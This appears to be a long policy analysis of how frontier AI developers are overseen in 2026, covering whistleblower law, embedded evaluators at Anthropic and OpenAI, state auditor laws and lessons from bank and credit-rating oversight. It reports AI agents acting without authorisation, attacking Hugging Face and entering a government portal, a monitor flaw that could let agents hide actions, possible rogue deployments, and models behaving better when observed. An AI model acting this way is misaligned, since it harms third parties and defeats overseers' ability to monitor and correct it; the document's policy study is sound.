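| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act |
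| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025 | Employees and contractors | Federal regulators, the US attorney general, Congress and managers | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, and failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| EU whistleblower directive, extended to the AI Act from August 2026 | People who learn of a breach through their work | The employer or public authorities, and the public in limited cases | Breaches of the AI Act |

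SB 53 would probably not protect an employee who sent information to METR, because its list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators. It would also have helped little in May. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and an engineer who had noticed odd traffic had no reason to expect harm on that scale. The law does require large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, which is better suited to vague concerns like these.

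The federal bill covers more people and more kinds of danger, and employers could not remove its protection by contract. Courts could order a company to reinstate a dismissed employee and pay twice the lost wages. But a hypothetical researcher who lost $200,000 in wages and $2 million in shares would receive $400,000 and still be $1.8 million worse off, unless a court also awarded damages for the shares.

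Of the three, only the EU directive expressly protects some disclosures to the public, for example when there is an imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act. A researcher in San Francisco can use the EU AI Office's reporting channel, but would probably have to rely on American law if fired for doing so.

### Confidentiality and disclosure

OpenAI had legitimate reasons to control some information. A description of an unrepaired weakness would help criminals, so OpenAI was right to warn the software's developer privately in July. The records also contained details about third parties and about how OpenAI trains its models, which rivals would want. If every employee could decide alone what to share, managers would probably let fewer people see sensitive material, and fewer people could then notice a danger.

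These reasons justify withholding technical details from the public until someone has fixed the weakness, but not keeping a victim uninformed. OpenAI could have told Services Australia in August that an agent had entered its portal, and sent the analysis later. If the warning had turned out to be wrong, the agency would have spent a few days' work on a false alarm.

Contact with an evaluator falls between these cases. METR had agreed to OpenAI's redactions, so if an employee had told it too much, the information would not have gone straight to the press. A company can reasonably ask staff to use a secure channel and keep a record of what they share. But if it also requires a manager's approval for each conversation, the evaluator will learn only what managers want it to know. This question has become more important because, according to thezvi, one of OpenAI's later contracts with evaluators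 restricts what the evaluator may publish from conversations with staff.

Employees can also put pressure on a company together, as staff did in a July 2026 letter about pacing AI development. OpenAI can replace three researchers, but its board learned in 2023 that the company could not do without most of its staff. By September the heads of the largest laboratories were saying publicly that progress was too fast, although that summer's break-ins had given them other reasons to say so. A joint letter suits a general demand like this because employees can sign it without revealing a secret. They could not have used such a letter to warn Services Australia that its portal was open to attack, because that would have required revealing one.

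## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only a short visit to OpenAI and a list of agreed questions. On 12 September 2026, about two weeks after they reported, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed much wider and more lasting access in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He urged the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, and said that Anthropic would, as a first step, let independent evaluators work inside the company.

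The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that these embedded evaluators would have continuing, "employee-like access". They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help judge whether models behaved as intended during and after training. Amodei thought companies would agree on common standards more easily if outsiders could verify that each was following them. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman replied that employee-like access was a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt it too.

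Developers have good reasons to keep some safety information secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) therefore proposes embedding outside evaluators who would see this information on the public's behalf and publish their conclusions. The public would then rely on the evaluators' judgment instead of the company's, so it matters who the evaluators are and what they can see.

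### The terms

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting company Accenture, on 18 September. Four weeks later it gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

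| Company and evaluator | Task | Team and duration | Contact with staff | Who pays | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, continuing | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like colleagues | METR | Anthropic has no veto but can make narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| Anthropic, Accenture | Testing models and their safeguards | A dedicated team, with investment planned over five years | Access more limited than METR's so far | Anthropic | Rights more limited than METR's so far |
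| OpenAI, Apollo | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people, four months | Staff whom OpenAI selects | Unclear | Two reports, with redactions for confidentiality but not for unfavourable findings |
| OpenAI, METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run at first | Unclear | METR | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned in 2027 | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Unclear | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
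| OpenAI, Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Unclear | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Unclear | Some findings |

None of the announced terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release.

METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest of the six, but they took some negotiation. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies wanted significant control over what outsiders published, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. It still withholds customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of its models from METR. The last exclusion could matter if a risk came from a model's design.

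Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluator, and only METR is in the highest. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow studies and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. Outside readers therefore need to know which tier a favourable review came from.

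### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Many AI safety researchers thought OpenAI's pilots fell far short of Altman's pledge, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluator's team.

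Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, if an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it some other way. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring tool had been switched off for a week, Apollo could report this after finding the gap in the tool's records. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

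This rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee can be mistaken or repeat a rumour. But the engineer would probably not want OpenAI to know about the conversation. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October think the whole structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. According to thezvi, one of them, Mikita Balesni, saw evaluators bargaining with OpenAI for slightly better access during his last week there. He asked colleagues why anyone was negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

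OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, also told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, wrote that evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company describes the pilots as a first phase and links them to its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi notes that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

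The pilots do not meet the pledge on any ordinary reading of "employee-like". The lack of standards is a weak excuse, because Anthropic had given METR much wider access a month earlier without them. OpenAI's better defence is that it has to start somewhere, and it plans to give Transluce broader access in early 2027. The narrow tasks are harder to defend than the missing Slack accounts. Amodei had listed checking whether a company follows its own safety practices as an evaluator's first job, and thezvi points out that none of the four pilots covers it.

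OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. METR wanted a broad survey of misbehaviour, including internal incidents, but the assessment will cover only one training run. METR can set its own priorities within that run, which is more freedom than it had when it studied the Hugging Face attack. The run is also an important one to assess because it is OpenAI's largest of its kind so far.

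### What earlier reviews changed

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year before its staff began working inside the company. In May 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6, a model released that February, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported this conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

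Suppose 20 employees answer such a survey and none thinks the model could replace a researcher. If a share *s* of all users thought it could, the chance of getting no such answer from 20 randomly chosen users would be (1 − *s*)²⁰. This stays above 5% until *s* reaches about 14%, so the survey could miss a view held by one user in eight. With 100 answers, the limit would be about 3%. Neither figure allows for users who misjudge the model, a problem METR had found in its own research on similar surveys.

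METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. Anthropic had given it a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's updated review. METR wrote the update to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and published it beside the original so that readers could see both judgements. The two organisations had followed the same steps in March, when METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by the same model and Anthropic sent it a revised version.

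These reviews made Anthropic improve its arguments, which is useful because a company that expects to be reviewed has a reason to argue more carefully. There is much less evidence that the reviews changed what Anthropic did with its models. Opus 4.6 had been available for about three months when METR published its May review, so a harsher verdict would have come too late to affect the release.

#### Four companies and a silent exit

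Later that month, METR published its first report on several companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one very hard to shut down. It expected this to become considerably easier within months.

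The companies could not veto the report, but any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew when the results looked bad. Companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR disclosed these changes only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant.

METR admitted that its need for good relations with companies influenced these choices. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and objected only to the more serious redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that were not particularly relevant to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its findings, and it deserves credit for being open about all this. But a politician would have learned very little from the report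 about which developer was the most careless.

The report's warning was also good. METR published it on 19 May, about a week before OpenAI's staff first noticed their agents' unauthorised activity, but the warning did not help them understand what that activity meant.

#### A three-week trial at OpenAI

On 21 July, the day OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The two worked at OpenAI until 11 August with access to code, documents and some technical staff. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor.

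OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, though the researchers had not checked the fixes. This is the clearest example of evaluators making a developer safer, and outsiders without access to the code would probably have missed much of what the researchers found. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

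That summary, published in October, is the closest thing so far to a public report from embedded evaluators at OpenAI. METR's *Updates* lists reviews, dated 20 October and 5 November, of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, but no general account of Anthropic from the six people now working there. Apollo's four months, counted from the announcement, end in mid-March 2027.

### Who counts as independent

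On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on the minimum conditions for embedding evaluators. Transluce's *Governance* explains that Transluce founded and chairs the forum, a network of outside evaluators, and that more than 200 people signed the letter. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton, wanted evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, an evaluator should

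- not be owned or governed by a frontier developer,
- have no other significant business with the developer, and
- accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since they announced a partnership in December 2025. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation work. Even if all of Anthropic's billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. Accenture could afford to lose that money, but it might be more reluctant to upset a partner whose products it helps to sell.

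Anthropic does not regard this as a lasting solution. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and the company told AFP that the money should eventually come from governments or a shared pool. Experiments on who pays auditors support that view. Accenture also has engineers and a large organisation, which the non-profits lack, so excluding every company with commercial ties would shrink an already small field.

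The forum's members also have an interest in strict rules on commercial ties, which would keep out large consulting companies and leave more of the work to non-profits like them. Stigler expected established organisations to favour rules that restrict entry. As with the licensing of AI developers, this does not make the rules bad. Most people would be suspicious of an auditor that sold other services to the company it audited.

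METR meets the conditions on payment more easily. It takes no money from AI companies or their executives, although they give it access and free use of their models. In August it said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Those ties may make METR more sympathetic to Anthropic than to other companies, though it publicly told Anthropic that a safety argument was inadequate.

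METR's main weakness is that it cannot study an unreleased model without the company's permission, even though its $71 million lets it pay salaries without relying on any one company. None of the forum's three conditions addresses this dependence. METR came closer in October, when it proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose redactions and limits on access. A company that refuses these terms can still choose another evaluator.

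### The comparison with bank examiners

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared METR's position to that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison is accurate for daily contact, since an embedded evaluator, like a resident examiner, can notice a decision while the company is still making it and ask the people responsible what they meant.

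METR has much less authority over Anthropic than bank examiners have over banks. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency places examiners in the largest national banks and pays them from compulsory fees on all the banks it supervises. A bank cannot dismiss an examiner or stop paying one who criticises it. Examiners have a legal right to inspect a bank's affairs and can question its officers under oath. If they find a problem, the agency can privately demand a correction, then issue a binding order, impose fines, remove executives and finally close the bank. METR can ask Anthropic to correct a problem and, if Anthropic refuses, publish its findings.

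METR can publish its findings, which bank examiners mostly cannot do because the law keeps theirs confidential. Anthropic could lose customers or face an inquiry after a bad review. In Bovens's terms, METR can help to hold the company to account if some other body acts on what it finds. California's attorney general is one body that could do so, having sued OpenAI in the week the company announced its pilots and cited the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. But a lawsuit takes years, while a bank regulator can issue an order within days.

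Examiners do not always use their legal powers. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had not pressed hard enough. In 2009, a review by the finance professor David Beim for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York described examiners as too deferential to the banks they watched. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, expects evaluators who work beside a developer's staff to become too deferential as well. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, she calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating evaluators between companies would help, but it would also make developers more nervous about their secrets.

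#### Six people and too much to read

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and that large banks get whole teams of examiners. Anthropic's search for break-ins like OpenAI's covered about 141,000 test records. If each of METR's six people read 20 such records a day and did nothing else, they would need 1,175 working days, or nearly five years. They will have to let AI systems do most of the reading, as METR did at OpenAI, and accept some mistakes.

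Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than one with none. By that standard, METR is better placed at Anthropic, whose staff may talk to it freely, than Apollo is at OpenAI. Chiodo also wants an audit team to include someone from every role in the development team, which is more roles than six people can cover.

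Transluce found in August that models changed their behaviour slightly depending on whom they seemed to be talking to, and gave more cautious answers to employees of AI companies. An embedded evaluator who logs in with a company account may therefore see better behaviour than the public will. Access to records of the models' everyday work would partly correct for this, because no evaluator would have been present when the models produced them.

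### Secrecy

The evaluators complain, with reason, that they get too little access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that external evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and little time, which can make their tests less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. The researchers therefore propose a common way to describe how much access an evaluator had, so that readers can judge how far to rely on the result.

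Companies have reasons for caution, however. An evaluator who works at several laboratories could carry one company's methods to another, even unintentionally. METR also reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its systems. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a small non-profit that holds secrets from four developers would be an attractive target. OpenAI's rule that the July researchers use its computers and leave them on the premises seems sensible.

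Redactions are harder to settle, because a fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Anthropic promised not to remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Edwards still expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions. METR's right to publicly disagree with a redaction is a partial safeguard, since a company that abused its power to redact would risk an embarrassing dispute. A judge or official who could read the whole text and decide what to redact would be a better safeguard.

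### An outsider who can stop the work

Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside supervisor who can stop a company's work as well as publish findings. The supervisor would not be paid by the company or answerable to it. They would read the full record of each important decision, including the names of employees who had objected, while the public would see a summary. Under the proposal, a company would first publish who can stop its work, then sign a contract giving an outsider that power, and a law would finally make the arrangement binding.

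A contract allowing an outside supervisor to halt training would go far beyond anything Anthropic or OpenAI has signed, but a company could break it and pay damages, or decline to renew it after an unwelcome stop. Managers might also share less information with someone who could halt a valuable training run. METR has its present access partly because it has no such power, so a supervisor with a contract would also need a firm right to information.

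False alarms would also be a problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of training runs are dangerous, and that the supervisor would stop 80% of those but also 5% of the safe ones. In 1,000 runs, it would stop 16 dangerous runs and 49 safe ones, so about three in four stops would be mistakes. This could still be worthwhile if a stop lasted a few days and a dangerous run might kill people, but it would be much harder to defend if each stop lasted six months. A short automatic halt, followed by a quick decision from a second body, would suit such a supervisor better than an unlimited veto.

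Rosenbacke and colleagues would measure success by how many decisions changed after somebody objected, rather than by the number of stops. The terms announced so far do not require Anthropic or OpenAI to publish the number of changed decisions, although it would reveal no trade secret and would show whether embedded evaluators make a difference before a release.

It also matters who gave the supervisor the power to stop work. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself at all, and notes that Amodei proposed slowing the race when his own company was winning it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators, and the people who would bear any harm have no say.

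Amodei responds that laws take time and AI is advancing quickly, so companies should act while legislatures work. That is a good reason to let METR in now, but it doesn't justify letting the companies choose their inspectors once a legislature is ready to decide who they should be. A law could let the evaluators keep their desks and computers while no longer letting the companies appoint them.

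## California and Illinois: auditors under state law

In 2026 Illinois and California began to regulate the auditors of AI companies. Illinois requires the largest developers to hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028. California has defined what makes an auditor independent but does not yet require anyone to hire one. Both states let companies choose their own auditors, although economists have good experimental evidence that this leads to false reports.

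### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, SB 1047, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut these models down and to hire an independent auditor every year, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He argued that it would curtail innovation, according to Local News Matters' *Newsom’s AI panel wants more transparency from companies and testing of models* (2025). He also objected that it regulated models based on their cost and size, regardless of how people used them.

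Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. In their March 2025 draft, they called for risk disclosure by companies, independent evaluation of models and protection for whistleblowers, according to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025). The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), followed in June.

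Newsom signed SB 53 that September. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or warn the authorities within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. The law also protects some employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for companies of this size. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

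GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Because companies have most of the expertise, the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. But legislators had removed the strongest means of verification from an earlier version of the bill, which required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor any material reasonably needed, with the results going to the attorney general. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that the bill's sponsors dropped the audits, which would have started in 2030, to address opponents' concerns. The legislature therefore followed the experts' advice on disclosure but left out much of their advice on verifying the disclosures.

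The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) shows that the same thing happened to at least three other California bills on AI. The committee quotes a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations, which called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". The groups said that auditors had no standard procedures and that nobody could discipline a bad one.

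This description of the profession was fair, but the associations offered it while opposing AB 1405, a bill to regulate auditors. If a state waits for the profession to mature before requiring audits, it may wait a long time, because few people will train as auditors when no one is required to hire them.

### What SB 813 and AB 1405 create

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditors in September 2026. The first, SB 813, creates a status called "independent verification organisation" for private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how these bodies apply for the status, what qualifies them and when they lose it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text and earlier versions.

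The second law, AB 1405, requires the agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may check whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains these rules on independence:

- An auditor may not have a financial or business relationship with the company that would be likely to impair its judgement, although a reasonable audit fee is allowed.
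- An auditor may not audit its own work.
- Nobody who worked for the company on the matter under audit in the past 12 months may take part.
- Nobody may seek a job with the company while auditing it.

SB 813 also allows a verification organisation to accept the market rate from the company it assesses, but not a fee that depends on the result.

The last rule in the list was stricter in an earlier version of AB 1405, which barred auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit. The final law lets them apply as soon as their part in the audit ends, which gives an auditor who hopes to be hired soon afterward a reason to be lenient.

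Even so, the rules could exclude some firms. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic might disqualify it from auditing Anthropic's compliance, depending on how the agency interprets the first rule. METR should easily qualify. Neither law gives an auditor the right to enter a company or see its models.

#### What a company gains

SB 813 states that no company has to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit. The original bill gave companies a strong incentive to volunteer, because certification would have been a defence in a lawsuit if a certified model hurt someone. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. In the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm, so a judge or jury can consider it alongside the other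 evidence.

This leaves companies with less reason to take part, though they might still want an audit to satisfy insurers and large customers, or to prepare for a compulsory scheme. But the legislature was probably right to remove the shield. If a certificate could defeat a lawsuit worth billions, a developer would pay a great deal for one that was easy to get, and people harmed by the model would go uncompensated when the auditor was wrong.

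The laws also do little to make the results public. A registered auditor must give the company a report that lists any deficiencies and anything the auditor could not examine. Neither law requires the company to publish this report or send it to the state. Verification organisations must report to the legislature every year on their methods, funding and governance, but they need not report what they found. A company that receives a damning report can therefore keep it private, unless the agency investigates the auditor or someone obtains the report in a lawsuit.

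### The November 2026 recommendations

After that summer's break-ins, Newsom ordered officials to implement both laws faster. He also asked four experts whether the state should go further, including whether it should require evaluators to work inside the companies. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* give its main proposals:

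- The state would set minimum safety standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- The state would license verification organisations and could revoke their licences.
- Officials would consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them.
- Developers would have 48 hours, not 15 days, to report critical incidents.
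- The state could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model.
- The state could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

Verification organisations would have continuing access to the models and would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Either embedded staff or a team that visits often could do this work.

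A shutdown order would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. It would take effect at once, and the company could challenge it in court. California does not currently have this power. A shutdown order would not have helped Hugging Face in July, because the attack was over before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Officials can only act on incidents that someone has noticed and reported, so the proposals on testing and reporting matter at least as much as the shutdown order.

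Newsom has now endorsed outside audits and a requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, two measures from the bill he vetoed in 2024. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to work quickly with legislators on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

#### The advisers' own interests

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's roles show how hard it is for California to find expert advisers with no stake in the outcome. He helped lead the 2025 group, then joined Anthropic's trust in January 2026. When the new recommendations appeared in November, he welcomed them as Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He was also one of Marta Ziosi's twelve co-authors on *Trust but Verify*, which reviewed a law that applies to Anthropic. There is no sign that the 2025 group favoured the industry, since it asked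 for more outside scrutiny than legislators were willing to impose, but readers of the 2026 review would want to know whom he worked for.

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University and one of the four experts of 2026, had a different kind of stake. She had spent years developing the theory behind verification organisations, which the report recommended making compulsory. Her expertise was a good reason to choose her, but it also made the panel unlikely to conclude that the idea was a mistake.

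### Annual audits in Illinois

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, with public support from OpenAI and Anthropic. It largely copies SB 53, including its $500 million revenue threshold, but adds the yearly audit that California had dropped. Auditors must have access to everything they reasonably need. Their report must state whether the developer substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the report, and the company publishes a summary.

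Illinois imposes a much stronger duty than California, and companies cannot keep a bad result from the state. But the audit mainly checks compliance. The law requires a developer to write and follow a safety framework, so an auditor can find that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. If the company never promised the test, there may be no violation. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the FAA still approved the plane with MCAS.

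The developer also hires the auditor. An auditor who reports a serious deviation may lose next year's contract, and the developer has a year to find a more lenient one.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow in scope to change what employers do. Matt O'Shaughnessy, who co-wrote the article, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it.

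### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the theory behind verification organisations in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident. It then licenses private regulators, and each AI developer must hire one of them. The private regulators decide how to achieve the outcomes and compete for customers, so they have a reason to invent cheaper, more accurate tests. The government supervises them and revokes the licence of any whose customers cause too much harm.

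Regulatory markets are meant to solve two problems, which Hadfield and Freedman call the technical deficit and the democratic deficit in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*. The technical deficit is that officials know too little to write detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months. The democratic deficit is that companies know enough, but nobody elected them to decide which risks other people should run. Elected governments would set the goals and leave specialists to work out how to meet them. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813.

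California's 2026 laws adopt only part of this design. They create a kind of licence, which the state can withdraw, but the state has not specified what outcome a verified model must achieve. Organisations that apply for the licence propose their own benchmarks and methods. A June version of SB 813 would have had a seven-member commission write safety standards, but the Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI. The final law instead has working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The November recommendations would restore the missing part by having the state set minimum standards.

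In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, policy analyst Keller Scholl argues that the whole approach will fail because developers will choose whichever verifier is fastest, cheapest and least demanding. A house buyer wants a strict fire inspector because a fire could injure or kill them, but a business that buys access to an AI model bears only a small part of the harm if the model helps someone make a weapon, so it may not care how strict the verifier was.

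Hadfield and Freedman would answer that the government can revoke a lenient verifier's licence. Whether this is enough depends on how likely the government is to catch the verifier. In an invented example, a verifier would lose $50 million in future fees if it failed an important client, and its licence is worth $200 million. Passing the client dishonestly is then profitable unless the chance of losing the licence is above one in four. If a system might cause a disaster once in fifty years, a false pass could easily stay hidden for longer than the verifier's managers expect to keep their jobs.

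Choice can also do damage when every verifier is honest. Suppose that each competent verifier has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, and that their mistakes are independent. If the state picks one, the flawed model passes 10% of the time. If the developer can try up to five and publish only a favourable result, the chance that it passes is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

Requiring companies to disclose every audit they commission, including those they abandon, would largely solve this second problem, but neither California law includes this requirement.

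Hadfield and Freedman support their case with historical examples. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body overseen by a government regulator, supervises thousands of American brokers, and another private body manages internet addresses. These examples show that a government can successfully delegate technical rules, but neither is a market. Brokers, for instance, cannot choose a more lenient authority. The examples therefore do not test competition, which is the part of the theory that Scholl attacks.

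### Credit ratings before 2008

The market for credit ratings does test it. In the 2000s, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid an agency to rate how likely investors were to lose money. The American government officially recognised the agencies, and many investors could hold only highly rated securities. Scholl writes that if an employee at one agency doubted that a bundle deserved the top rating, the bank could take the bundle to a more compliant competitor.

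A federal inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that the agency Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Conflicts of interest explain only part of this failure, because the rating agencies also made honest mistakes, especially in assuming that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once.

Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn separated the effect of competition from these mistakes in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011). They studied ordinary corporate bonds as a third agency, Fitch, gained business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Where Fitch had gained more business, the two older agencies gave more favourable ratings, and the ratings became less useful for predicting defaults. This is strong evidence for Scholl's view, because regulatory markets rely on competition to improve checking.

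Penalties did not deter the agencies, since they came years after the event and did not threaten the agencies' survival. Scholl adds that an accounting firm for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000. Governments are also reluctant to put a large auditor out of business when only a few exist, and AI has fewer qualified evaluators than finance has accountants.

Competition between private checkers can work where the test leaves little room for leniency, but AI has few tests of this kind. American manufacturers of electrical equipment choose among about twenty federally recognised private laboratories, which test against detailed published standards. If one laboratory passes a cable that overheats, another can repeat the test and show that the first was wrong.

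### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Starting in the 1990s, the state required its most polluting factories to commission a yearly audit of their emissions from auditors they chose and paid. Gujarat also certified auditors and limited how long they could work for the same factory, so its system resembled the one California is building.

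Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They report the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Of 473 factories, they randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the rest under the old one. For two years, the new system changed several things:

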